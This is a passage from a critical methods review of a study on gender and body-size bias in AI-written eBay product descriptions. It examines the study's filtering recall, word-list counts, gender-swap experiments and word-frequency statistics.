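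Some descriptions are toxic. The guidelines' example is a description of an old issue of *Playboy* that uses a slur for women, and the test with profane inputs produced a few more. Kelly and colleagues conclude that toxicity matters more on platforms where sellers write their own titles or can list adult items.

Erasure, which means that a group is missing or rarely mentioned, is hard to find this way because a reviewer can comment on a phrase in a description much more easily than on the absence of one. The annotators were also not asked about it. The closest thing the reviewers found was wording such as "men and women", which leaves out nonbinary people. Kelly and colleagues treat it as an exclusionary norm, as Gallegos and colleagues do with "both genders". The listings themselves have a bigger omission, which Kelly and colleagues name as a limitation. eBay's clothing departments are only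 for men or women, so the study could compare only those two groups.

### How much could GPT-4o have missed?

Kelly and colleagues knew that GPT-4o might discard biased descriptions. To check, the first author read 200 randomly selected descriptions that it hadn't flagged, and found no bias in any of them. The team took this as evidence that GPT-4o's recall was high.

Finding nothing in 200 texts means the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the rule for surgeons who have done an operation many times without a particular complication. If an event hasn't happened in $n$ cases, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$.

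The rule is easy to derive. If a share $p$ of the discarded descriptions is biased, the chance of drawing 200 of them without hitting a biased one is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding none:

$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{200} = 1.5\%$$

If the 200 came from the 7,407 descriptions that GPT-4o discarded, it could have missed up to about 110 biased ones (1.5%), nearly as many as the 120 it kept. In that worst case, its recall would be 120/230, or about 52%, even if every description it kept was biased. The check is also consistent with no misses. But to lower the worst case to ten missed descriptions, the first author would have had to read roughly 2,000 texts and find no bias in any of them. The toxicity result is much firmer by the same rule, because none in 10,000 means a rate of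 at most about 0.03%, assuming that the annotators and Perspective can recognize toxic text.

The study's later counts suggest that GPT-4o missed a fair number of biased descriptions. After drawing up the categories, Kelly and colleagues searched 50,000 GPT-3.5 descriptions from the same month for telltale phrases. Phrases about body size, such as "fits most women", appeared in about 500, which implies about 100 in a sample of 10,000. Phrases such as "designed for women" appeared in 8.6% of descriptions of clothing, shoes and accessories. The original sample had about 2,200 such descriptions, so roughly 190 should have contained one of these phrases. Even if the two groups overlap completely, about 190 descriptions would have wording that the study counts as exclusionary, but GPT-4o kept only 120 for all kinds of bias combined.

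Some of the missing descriptions may be among the 2,473 that the annotators didn't flag. GPT-4o never received those, and Kelly and colleagues don't report checking them. If GPT-4o had discarded most of the missing ones, the first author would probably have found one or two among the 200. Perhaps none turned up by chance, or perhaps people don't see a problem with "designed for women" on a women's shirt until an expert objects to it.

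Solaiman and colleagues warn that tests for stereotypes can also make the opposite error and flag harmless text, such as a factual statement that many people in some population are lactose intolerant. Kelly and colleagues think GPT-4o rarely made this error, because the experts commented on bias in the vast majority of the 120 descriptions. But the experts knew that these descriptions had already been flagged, and their task was to find problems. Mixing in a few dozen unflagged descriptions would have shown how often the experts objected to those too.

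This matters less for drawing up categories than it would for counting cases. A single example can suggest a category, so the common kinds of bias would still turn up even if the filter lost half the cases at random. The greater risk is that the filter consistently misses one kind of bias, which the experts would then never see. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have had such "blind spots".

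### Who did the judging

The human annotators may have had blind spots too. All 20 described themselves as white, and all but one were under 35. When asked about their family situation, only one mentioned having children, although several of the phrases at issue were about mothers. Kelly and colleagues list the annotators' similarity, particularly in race, as a limitation. It may have done less damage than expected, because the annotators flagged far too much, and a whole topic could more easily have been lost in the steps that used GPT-4o.

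Kelly and colleagues' failure to have any descriptions labelled twice is harder to excuse. They used one annotator per description to cover as many as possible, but having a second annotator label 500 of them would have added only 5% to the work. It would have shown whether all the annotators shared the misunderstanding about baseball fans or a few of them produced most of the flags.

The annotators, like the experts, worked for an e-commerce company. Employees know how listings work, but they may also be so used to sales language that they no longer notice some of it. Shoppers and sellers weren't asked. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) shows what asking users can add. Its taxonomy of AI harms is based entirely on social media posts and didn't start from an existing list. It fully covered 13 entries in an expert taxonomy from MIT, partly covered eight and missed three. It also included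 harms that the experts' list lacked, such as the grief people feel when a company discontinues their AI companion. Shoppers may have less to post about a dress description than about a lost companion, but their complaints would at least help check the six categories.

### Why draw up categories for a single task?

Kelly and colleagues argue that a more general analysis would have made these problems "difficult or impossible to identify". The general taxonomies partly support this, because two of the three deliberately leave out specific uses. Weidinger and colleagues exclude risks that depend on a particular application, except for general chatbots, and Solaiman and colleagues wrote their seven categories for systems without a predetermined use. Gallegos and colleagues do discuss tasks, and observe that bias takes a different form in each. For example, a translation program may default to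 the masculine form when translating "I am happy" into French. Rauh and colleagues add that harmful outputs are hard to identify without an application in mind, since wording that is fine in a news summary may be inappropriate in a customer service chat.

Someone would need to know how eBay works to think of checking for body-size bias in a phrase like "suitable for women of all sizes". The phrase may be true in a shop that stocks a dress in every size. But clothes on eBay are generally second-hand, and the seller usually has one dress in one size, so there the phrase implies that most women's sizes don't count.

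The sentence about all sizes clearly fits the general definition of an exclusionary norm, and a careful reader with that definition could have caught it, so "impossible" is too strong. But nothing in the general lists gives a reader a reason to look at clothing sizes.

Researchers have also drawn up specific categories for other tasks and groups. *TALES* (2025), a taxonomy of how culture appears in AI-written stories, argues that general surveys do not adequately define what it means for a system to be culturally representative in a specific context of use. *DisaBench* (2026) sorts harms to disabled people into twelve categories. One covers pity and glorification, which a general list could easily omit because neither is hostile.

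*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) criticizes benchmarks for usually stopping at high-level categories, although researchers have identified hundreds of finer ones. It also calls for justified thresholds that separate trivial differences from serious ones. The eBay categories are detailed enough, but they have no such thresholds. For example, Kelly and colleagues count four uses of "boy" in one paragraph about track pants as exclusionary, but they don't say whether two would count.

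The categories may also fit eBay better than they fit product descriptions in general. Kelly and colleagues note that the categories rest largely on two models, one platform and English text, though they expect them to be useful in marketing and advertising as well. They estimate that the expert review took four to eight hours in total, so other researchers could easily repeat it. Repeating it with listings from Amazon or Etsy would show which of the six categories depend on eBay's departments and its second-hand clothes.

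## How often do descriptions assume a buyer's gender or body size?

In the eBay study, stock phrases about body size appeared in about one in ten clothing descriptions from GPT-3.5 and one in seven from eBay's internal model. Fewer than one description in a thousand mentioned a buyer's gender that wasn't in the listing. Kelly and colleagues measured these assumptions by searching 50,000 descriptions from each model for fixed lists of words and phrases. Both results depend heavily on which words are on the lists, and some obvious ones are missing.

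### A size L "for all shapes and sizes"

The body size list has 28 phrases, such as "any size", "fits most women" and "regular sized women". For men's clothing, Kelly and colleagues replaced the words for women with "man" and "men". The table gives the share of clothing descriptions that contained at least one phrase, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Women's clothing | Men's clothing |
|---|---|---|
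| GPT-3.5 | 10.7% of 2,649 (9.5 to 11.9%) | 9.4% of 2,250 (8.2 to 10.6%) |
| Internal model | 14.3% of 2,183 (12.9 to 15.8%) | 14.2% of 1,874 (12.6 to 15.8%) |

Neither model shows a clear difference between women's and men's clothing. The internal model's rates are almost identical. For GPT-3.5 the gap is 1.3 percentage points, and a standard test divides that gap by the amount of random variation to expect in samples of this size:

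$$z = \frac{p_w - p_m}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_w}+\frac{1}{n_m}\right)}} = \frac{0.107-0.094}{0.0086} \approx 1.5$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_m$ are the rates for women's and men's clothing, $n_w$ and $n_m$ are the numbers of descriptions, and $p$ is the rate for both together. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when $z$ is above 1.96. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a slightly higher rate for men's clothing to a rate about 3 points higher for women's.

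Kelly and colleagues write that exclusionary statements about size appeared "particularly for products targeted towards women". Their count doesn't support this, but it was poorly suited to showing such a difference because it used the same list of phrases for both genders and left out wording specific to women's listings. The main omission was "curves", as in a dress that "will show off your curves", which assumes that the buyer has them.

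The list also misses phrases that aren't specific to women. One of the experts objected to a size 4 dress described as "a great fit for most", but a search wouldn't find that description because the list contains only "fit for most women". It would also miss the worked example in the annotation guidelines, a dress "suitable for women of all ages and sizes", because the words "all sizes" don't appear together. Nor would it find the trousers whose waistband will "effortlessly adapt to your body". The true rates are therefore probably higher than the table shows, and the gap between women's and men's clothing could be different too.

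To validate the list, Kelly and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen hits for each phrase and found no false positives. This is good evidence of precision, but the check did not measure recall, which they could have estimated by reading a few hundred clothing descriptions that the list had not flagged.

It is less clear that every hit is a harm. "Regular sized women" implies that other women are irregular. "All shapes and sizes" sounds like an attempt to welcome everyone, and its main problem is that a single second-hand size L doesn't fit everyone. A buyer who wears a size S could feel left out by that phrase, as the expert suggested about the size 4 dress, or could just see that it's false. Kelly and colleagues don't report how many hits each phrase produced, so the 10% and 14% could consist mostly of milder phrases like "all shapes and sizes."

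### Is it biased to repeat what the seller entered?

The second category, target group exclusion, is wording that shuts out some genders. Kelly and colleagues first counted gendered words from a list of 32, including "woman", "ladies", "grandpas" and "dudes". GPT-3.5's descriptions of clothing, shoes and accessories contained 1.90 of these words on average, and the internal model's contained 1.99.

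Those averages are hard to interpret. Two mentions in every description would give about the same average as four mentions in half of them and none in the rest. Only the second pattern includes descriptions like the track pants listing, which uses "boy" four times. One of the two mentions may also just be "women's" copied from the title.

More explicit phrases, such as "designed for women" and "made for men", appeared in 8.6% of GPT-3.5's descriptions in these categories and 11.4% of the internal model's. A seller could reasonably call these phrases accurate, since the seller chose the department and the manufacturer probably did design the women's shoe for women. Shoppers also need to know the department, because a men's size 9 shoe in the US is longer than a women's size 9.

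The annotation guidelines partly support the seller here. One of their examples describes an extra-small blouse as "made for women's regular sizes", and the expected answer on exclusionary norms is "no" because "Regular" was the seller's term. (eBay's form offers sellers "Regular" as a size type, alongside "Plus" for women and "Big & Tall" for men.) But the seller had also entered "Women". A search for "made for women" would flag this description, so the count would treat it as exclusionary even though it is acceptable under the guidelines.

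Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that anyone who claims a text erases something has to specify several things. Two of these can help with this problem, although the paper doesn't discuss product listings. The first is the base knowledge, meaning the information the text is supposed to reflect. For example, it would be unreasonable to blame a translation for omitting something that was never in the original. The second is an alternative, a version of the text that would do less to reproduce an unjust pattern.

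In a clothing listing, the department is part of the base knowledge, so naming it once is faithful to the input. The experts objected to "Designed exclusively for men", which goes beyond the input because no seller's form includes the word "exclusively". The track pants description could use "boys' track pants" once and "your child" after that. This would give the buyer the same information, so the other three uses of "boy" need some other justification.

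This test seems fairer than a blanket rule for or against gendered words, but it requires comparing each description with its input, which a search for "designed for women" doesn't do. The 8.6% and 11.4% figures therefore mix accurate statements with exclusionary ones in unknown proportions. A better count would ignore the first mention of the seller's department and flag later mentions, along with words like "exclusively" and "only".

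### "Moms and dads"

Some phrases name two genders and leave out everyone else. Kelly and colleagues searched for seven pairs, including "men and women", "boys and girls" and "moms and dads", in either order and joined by "and" or "or". These phrases appeared in 10.6% of GPT-3.5's descriptions of baby items, 6.1% for toys and 3.1% for sporting goods. The internal model's rates were 11.0%, 6.0% and 2.2%.

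The rate for baby items is the highest but also the least certain. Only 0.32% of the listings in the annotation sample, which came from the same month as the GPT-3.5 data, were for baby products. If the larger dataset had the same mix, it contained about 160 baby products, and the 10.6% rate represents around 17 descriptions. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 15%. Toys made up nearly 10% of listings, so the rate for toys would represent about 300 descriptions.

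These phrases are harder to justify as faithful to the listing than "designed for women" is. A baby bottle isn't listed in a men's or women's department, so nothing in the listing requires the model to mention moms or dads. Even when the seller has marked sports equipment as unisex, "suitable for adults" would convey as much as "suitable for men and women". But many people use "boys and girls" to mean all children, and the phrase probably bothers far fewer readers than "exclusively for men" does. The model could also easily use "parents" and "children" instead, which are shorter.

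The search misses some versions of the phrase. Its list has "moms and dads" but no singular form, so it would not flag the Yahtzee set for "mom, dad, and the kids".

The study also compares only men's and women's products, because eBay has no other clothing departments. Kelly and colleagues argue that an input with a third gender would not show how the model behaves in real use. *A Use-Case Specific Dataset for Measuring Dimensions of Responsible Performance* (Sagae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar choice in a set of 7,047 Amazon product records, built at the company's cloud division for testing AI-written descriptions. The dataset labels product categories as associated with men, women or "any", a catch-all that includes nonbinary associations. A developer using those labels could not tell a description that serves nonbinary buyers badly from one for a product with no particular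 audience.

Adding a third gender to the test would reveal more, but the models may stereotype that group too. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products, with reasons, for people of different genders and races. The product names that set nonbinary people apart contained words such as "inclusive" and "genderneutral", alongside ordinary ones like "skincare" and "bottle". The study was small, with 225 responses, but it suggests that the model treated being nonbinary, but not being a man, as a shopping interest.

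Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, found that creative writing from three models tested in August 2024 portrayed nonbinary and bisexual people more negatively than other groups and focused on the hardships in their lives. Those models are old now, and a product description leaves less room for hardship than a story does. Still, adding a "nonbinary" department wouldn't necessarily improve descriptions. For many products, it may be simpler to have the model mention gender less.

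### Forty-three guesses in 50,000

In the third category, target group assumptions, the model adds a gender that the listing doesn't contain. To find these cases, Kelly and colleagues searched for the same 32 gendered words in descriptions from product categories where the input doesn't include gender or department. The search produced fewer than 150 hits per model, which they read to remove false positives, such as summaries of film plots and text about musicians. That left 43 cases for GPT-3.5 and 45 for the internal model, or about 0.09% of the 50,000 descriptions from each model.

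The models' guesses about gender were quite conventional. They treated dolls, jewelry, microwaves and baby supplies as products for women or girls, and tools, flasks, beer signs and decorations with basketball or motorcycle themes as products for men. Reviewers mentioned the phrase "man cave" more than any other.

The 0.09% figure makes these guesses look rarer than they are, because most of the 50,000 descriptions could never have counted. A listing for a women's blouse already specifies a gender, so its description can't count as a guess. Kelly and colleagues don't report how many products were eligible, but their other results suggest that they left out a large group. About 300 of GPT-3.5's toy descriptions should contain phrases like "boys and girls", and both words are among the 32, so a search of all toys would have produced far more than 150 hits. They must have either excluded most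 toys, perhaps because sellers can enter a gender for them, or not counted the paired phrases.

Even among eligible products, the risk varies widely, because a model has much more reason to mention gender when describing a baby bottle than a coin, stamp or phone cable. The study gives no breakdown by product, which would be more useful to a developer than the overall rate. If a hypothetical five of the 43 cases were baby products, the rate among the roughly 160 such products in the data would be about 3%, more than thirty times the published figure.

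The list also misses many guesses about gender. It includes "mom", "grandma" and "sister" but not "wife", "husband", "son", "daughter", "her" or "him", so the search would miss a necklace described as "a perfect gift for her" or a drill described as "ideal for your husband". These are natural ways to guess a gender in sales language, because many products are bought as presents.

Other researchers' lists have different gaps. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, uses 21 words for each gender. They include all six of the missing words above, but not "mom", "dad" or "grandma". *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) criticizes hand-made lists for covering too few words and tending to go out of date. It proposes looking up each word in online dictionaries and checking whether the definition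 contains a clearly gendered word. This should catch "wife", for example, if its definition contains "woman".

A longer word list would also have produced more false positives. At most about 70% of the original hits were false positives, mostly from films, music and similar products. "Her" and "his" are common in descriptions of novels, biographies and films, so adding them would have given Kelly and colleagues many more hits to read. But they were already checking every hit by hand, and a few hundred more would have been manageable. Searching for whole phrases such as "gift for her" would have reduced the work.

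So the true number of guesses is probably well above 43, but there's no evidence that they are common. One reason may be that descriptions usually address the buyer as "you", which has no gender. Models guess more readily when they have to refer to someone in the third person. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts about people, either as journalism or to make them funnier. They call it misgendering when a model changes a gender given in the original, and gendering when it adds one where the original had none.

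In the *ProText* results, models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time when the original text used "he" or "she". Without those pronouns, they often added a stereotypical gender, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. In one case, Gemini turned a social worker of unstated gender into "the nice lady". Assumptions about a product's target group are the same kind of addition. The results suggest checking descriptions that mention a recipient or a wearer, such as those for gifts and children's products, before descriptions that refer only to "you".

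### What happens when models have to guess

Language models may associate products with gender even when they rarely guess a buyer's gender in descriptions. *The LLM Wears Prada* (Luca, Beneduce and colleagues, 2025) tested for such associations directly by asking models to guess shoppers' gender from their purchases.

The study used Amazon purchase histories from 2018 to 2022, donated by US shoppers who also answered a survey. Removing shared accounts and the 2.5% of people who hadn't answered "male" or "female" left 1,781 women and 1,668 men, with an average of 272 purchases each. The models received a list of product categories, such as "skin moisturizer" or "electronic cable", and had to predict whether the buyer was male or female and briefly explain why. The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five: Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, QwQ, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

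Luca and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The models scored between 0.67 and 0.70, which is better than chance but not impressive. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 on groups of nearly equal size.

The purchases themselves seem to contain much more information about gender than that. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the same dataset. The classifiers' AUC was about 0.9 overall, and about 0.97 for people who lived alone and didn't share an account. AUC here is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man. AUC and F1 are different scales, and the classifiers had the advantage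 of learning from shoppers whose gender was known. Berke and colleagues also helped them by adding "men" or "women" to a product's category whenever the word appeared in its title. Even so, the language models' general ideas about men's and women's shopping seem a poor substitute for data on what they actually buy.

The models' explanations also suggest that they relied on gender stereotypes. Gemma classified one man as a woman partly because of his tooth whitener and skin cleanser, although 17.2% of the men in the data had bought such products. For another man, its explanation cited jewelry, a planner, drinking cups and a large number of books, described as "likely books with themes appealing to women", although its explanation for the first man had described books as gender-neutral. The models also associated DVD players with men and medical supplies with women, but the purchase data showed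 the reverse.

However, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. One GPT-4o explanation gives the prediction as "male" and then lists reasons to think the buyer is a woman, though this may be an error in the table. The comparison with real purchases is stronger evidence because it uses the predictions themselves.

The test is also slightly unfair, because nobody can guess a stranger's gender from a shopping list without relying on generalizations about men and women. The wide definition of stereotyping would count every answer, including the correct ones, while Blum's narrower definition would pick out mistakes like those about DVD players. Those mistakes are more informative, since a model that merely reflected shopping habits wouldn't make them.

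In a second version of the prompt, Luca and colleagues told the models to make sure the answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes. F1 fell by only 0.008 on average. The models declined to answer more often, in 2.2% of cases for QwQ and up to 7.1% for GPT-4o. The products most strongly tied to each gender became somewhat less predictable. For Gemma, cooktops and dinnerware dropped off the women's list, and socks appeared on the men's. But the explanations still cited electronics as a sign of a male buyer, though with more caveats. The second prompt also left out the request to explain the decision, so the added instruction may not have caused all of these changes.

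A marketplace might hope to fix its descriptions with a similar instruction. The result with shopping histories is discouraging, but Luca and colleagues asked the models to avoid stereotypes while still choosing between male and female. A model that describes a baby bottle doesn't have to choose, and an instruction such as "don't mention a gender unless the seller did" would be much easier to follow and to check. Neither they nor Kelly and colleagues tested such an instruction.

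## What changes in a description when only the gender changes?

Most clothing listings on eBay already state a gender, so the model usually doesn't have to guess. It can still stereotype by praising different things about the men's and women's versions of the same product. Kelly and colleagues tested for this by changing only the gender in the input. The descriptions differed so consistently that a simple program could identify the intended gender more than 90% of the time, even with words like "boy" and "women" hidden.

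The experiment covers two of their six categories, bias in advertised features and product–activity associations.

### Why comparing real listings can mislead

Counting how often a word such as "comfort" appears in men's and women's descriptions doesn't isolate the effect of gender, because the two departments hold different products. If men's clothing includes more sportswear, as Kelly and colleagues point out, "comfort" will appear there more often for that reason alone.

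A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model mentions comfort in 60% of sportswear descriptions and 20% of all others, regardless of gender. If sportswear makes up half of men's listings and a fifth of women's, then 40% of men's descriptions will mention comfort, against 28% of women's. This gap of 12 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in product mix.

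Even if a researcher compares jeans only with jeans, men's and women's pairs still differ in brand, fabric, colour and price. Matching on all four would leave very few listings to compare.

### Swapping the gender

A counterfactual pair avoids the problem because both inputs describe the same item. The method is older than language models. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications, varying the applicant's name. Applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

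Changing the gender in a listing takes more care than changing a name. The floral maxi dress from the annotation guidelines, for example, has "Women" in both its category path and its department field, and a researcher would have to change every mention. Everything else stays the same, including the colour, so the test leaves out any stereotypes the model associates with pink. The gap between real men's and women's listings could therefore be wider than the gap within pairs.

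Pairs also help show whether an activity came from the listing or was added by the model. In a pair made from the pencil skirt listing, both versions would contain the occasions the seller entered, so weddings would appear about equally often in the descriptions of each if the model only repeated those occasions.

The amount of other information in the input can matter too. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had three models write short messages about energy and climate for men or for women. The messages for men were more assertive, those for women put more weight on warmth and care, and the differences grew when the prompt also specified a theme and a region. A test with bare inputs might therefore understate the gap, so it helps that Kelly and colleagues built their pairs from real listings. (Research on persuasion uses paired prompts as well, including *Analysing Differences in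 Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026).)

One description of each version isn't enough, because a model's word choice is partly random. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, gives the example of a chatbot that ignores the user's gender and suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half. If its responses to a woman and a man are compared in pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering in a quarter of them, which looks like a stereotype. The reverse will happen in another quarter. The researchers therefore subtract the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this example.

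Kelly and colleagues dealt with randomness by generating a lot of text. They made pairs for 50 products and had each model write 500 descriptions per pair, presumably 250 for each gender, or 25,000 descriptions per model. They then masked gendered terms such as "boy", which would have given the gender away, and trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into groups, on the remaining words and pairs of neighbouring words.

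### Tough jeans for boys, flattering jeans for girls

In descriptions of a pair of children's jeans, the words that best predicted "boy" included "adventure", "toughest" and "lasting", while those that best predicted "girl" included "dressy", "fashion", "silhouette" and "flattering". This is bias in advertised features, because both inputs gave the same information about the jeans and the model had no evidence that the boys' pair was tougher than the girls'.

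Kelly and colleagues link these words to the stereotypes that boys are active and need durable clothes, while girls care about fashion and how they look. They are especially concerned about "silhouette", which they read as leaning toward objectification in text about children.

The word "silhouette" needs checking in context because it can refer to the outline of the garment or of the wearer. The instructions for the expert reviewers include a description of men's New Balance sneakers with "a traditional silhouette", where the word describes the shoe and isn't objectifying. "Flattering" is stronger evidence of objectification because it describes the jeans' effect on the girl's looks.

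The sunglasses pair shows the other category, product–activity associations. "Hiking", "beach" and "outdoor activities" were associated with the men's version, while "running errands", "lounging" and "town" (as in a night out on the town) were associated with the women's.

This supports the reviewer who objected to a women's coat being recommended for "running errands", although the product here is sunglasses. Sunglasses are a clearer test than clothing, because men and women need the same sun protection on a hike.

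The word "beach" helps identify descriptions of the men's sunglasses, but it's hard to name a stereotype that ties men to beaches. Any list of distinguishing words is likely to include a few like this.

Kelly and colleagues list the words for only two pairs, the jeans and the sunglasses. They say the analysis confirms what their reviewers observed about activities, but readers can't check whether the other 48 products follow the same pattern.

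### What does 90% accuracy show?

An accuracy above 90% sounds as if the descriptions for men and women were almost entirely different. They may not be. Suppose that "a timeless classic" appears in 92% of the men's texts and 2% of the women's, and that everything else is identical. A classifier that checks only for this phrase will be right about 92% of the men's texts and 98% of the women's, so its accuracy is

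$$\frac{0.92 + 0.98}{2} = 0.95$$

The phrase is harmless, and a developer could remove the whole difference by deleting it.

The same accuracy can come from many small differences. Suppose that 41 words each appear, independently, in 60% of one gender's texts and 40% of the other's. No single word would help much in guessing the gender, but a majority vote among all 41 would be right about 90% of the time. A model that wrote this way would be much harder to fix.

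Low accuracy wouldn't show that a model is free of stereotypes either. If "turn heads everywhere you go" appeared in 5% of women's descriptions and none of the men's, and the texts were otherwise alike, a classifier could reach only 52.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. High accuracy shows that the descriptions differ, which is also how Kelly and colleagues interpret it, but you have to read the words to tell whether the difference is a stereotype.

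Kelly and colleagues also don't describe testing their classifier on texts it hadn't seen, though they probably did, since this is standard practice. Without such a test, high accuracy could simply mean that the classifier had memorized its training texts. They also don't say which gendered terms they masked. If they used the 32 words from their counts of gendered language, "her", "feminine" and "husband" would have stayed in the text and made the task easier. A useful check would be to split the women's descriptions at random into two groups and train a classifier to tell them apart. Its accuracy should be about 50%, and a much higher score would point to a flaw in the procedure.

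The choice of products limits the result more. Kelly and colleagues picked the 50 items by hand from descriptions that annotators and GPT-4o had flagged as potentially biased and their reviewers had then highlighted. This was a sensible way to look for stereotypes, and the hundreds of new descriptions per pair show that the differences weren't due to chance in a single draft. But to estimate how common such differences are in eBay's whole catalogue, they would have needed to draw the products at random.

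### Measuring one word at a time

The researchers in this experiment set the gender themselves, so they don't need to predict it. They want to know how it changes the words. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) make this point about political speech in *Fightin' Words*. They argue that a classifier infers a senator's party from word choice, even though party plausibly influences word choice. They recommend measuring each word directly.

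A common measure is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a word in two sets of texts. In Islam's worked example, "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in messages for men and 10 of 600 in messages for women. Adding 1 to each count, to avoid dividing by zero, gives (26/476) ÷ (11/591), or about 2.9. (The paper prints 2.47, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.)

Simple measures can rank the wrong words highest. Monroe and colleagues compared what Democratic and Republican senators said about abortion in 1999 and 2000. When they ranked words by the difference in how often each party used them, very common words like "to" and "the" ranked highest. When they used the logarithm of the odds ratio, the top words were rare ones, such as "Chinese" and "bankruptcy", that a few speakers happened to mention.

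Their solution has two parts. They add imaginary text to both sides, in which each word has its ordinary frequency. Statisticians call this a prior, and it pulls every word toward "no difference" unless the real texts provide enough evidence. They then divide the result by its uncertainty. For men's and women's descriptions, the formulas are

$$\delta_w = \ln\frac{y_w^{m}+\alpha_w}{n^{m}+\alpha_0-y_w^{m}-\alpha_w} - \ln\frac{y_w^{f}+\alpha_w}{n^{f}+\alpha_0-y_w^{f}-\alpha_w}$$

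$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w^{m}+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_w^{f}+\alpha_w}}}$$

Here $y_w^m$ and $y_w^f$ are the number of times word $w$ appears in the men's and women's texts, $n^m$ and $n^f$ are the total word counts of those texts, $\alpha_w$ is the word's count in the imaginary text, and $\alpha_0$ is the total word count of the imaginary text.

Kelly and colleagues don't give counts for individual words, so these numbers for the sunglasses are invented. Each gender has 20,000 words of description, and the prior adds 2,000 words, in which "and" appears 80 times, "hiking" once and "kayaking" 0.1 times.

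| Word | Men's texts | Women's texts | Difference in count | Log-odds ratio ($\delta$) | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 860 | 800 | 60 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| hiking | 60 | 10 | 50 | 1.72 | 5.2 |
| kayaking | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.43 | 1.1 |

The raw difference ranks "and" first, and the log-odds ratio ranks "kayaking" first, even though it appears only three times. The $z$ score ranks "hiking" first. The log-odds ratio for "hiking" is 1.72, so the odds of the word are about 5.6 times as high in the men's texts.

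A high $z$ shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is large. A model can write as much text as a researcher wants, so even a small difference can reach a high $z$. With ten times as many descriptions and the same rates, the $z$ for "and" would rise to nearly 5, although the difference would still be trivial. Researchers who test thousands of words should also expect some to pass the usual cutoff of 1.96 by chance.

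Reporting percentages next to each $z$, such as the shares of men's and women's descriptions that mention hiking, would therefore help. Developers would learn far more from these than from a classifier's accuracy, and Kelly and colleagues could calculate them from the texts they already have.

### Which differences are fair?

Some differences between men's and women's descriptions are accurate. Manufacturers often cut women's jeans with more room at the hips, and a buyer would want to know that. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that fairness research tends to ignore such cases. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks (standard tests for language models) it reviews, 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. One of them defines social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice". By that definition, everything the eBay classifier picked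 up would be bias, including correct statements about the cut.

Wang and colleagues distinguish tests of fact, tests of values, and tests of correlation, which only record what a model associates with each group. The swapped-gender experiment is a correlation test. Wang and colleagues consider such tests useful for finding places to investigate, but too underspecified to show which differences a model ought to make.

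The factual test for a claim in a product description is whether it would be equally true of the version for the other gender. Sunglasses that suit a hike do so whoever wears them, so being sold in the men's department is no reason to mention hiking. "Cut for narrower shoulders" could be true of a women's jacket and false of a men's. But the model has seen only a form, not the jacket, so it is guessing from the department unless the seller mentioned the shoulders.

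Differences are harder to judge when they may reflect what buyers want. If only the boys' description says "toughest", parents of girls who climb trees learn less about jeans that are just as strong. A shop might reply that parents of boys ask about durability more often, which could be true on average. But mentioning durability to everyone takes only one extra phrase, so I don't find that reply very convincing for jeans.

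Telling a model to ignore gender could remove the accurate differences too. Wang and colleagues found that some methods for reducing bias can backfire in this way. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often can recognize relevant differences, but default to equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it at once. Splitting the task into those two steps improved results for ten models on four benchmarks. A marketplace could similarly have the model list what the department implies about the garment, then write the description. The benchmarks test fairness decisions, though, so the method might not help with sales text.

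Someone also has to decide which of the remaining differences are harmful, and 25,000 descriptions are too many to read. Eloundou and colleagues used an LLM to judge this. When the prompt showed which response went to which gender, the LLM classified nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the labels. They fixed this by hiding the labels and having the LLM rate whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and which assignment would make it one. Its ratings for gender correlated strongly with those of human raters.

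Eloundou and colleagues used this method and found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of ChatGPT responses overall, but the rate for GPT-3.5 was above 2% when users asked for a story. OpenAI still lists a first-person fairness evaluation in its GPT-5.6 system card, the 2026 document that reports the model's safety tests.

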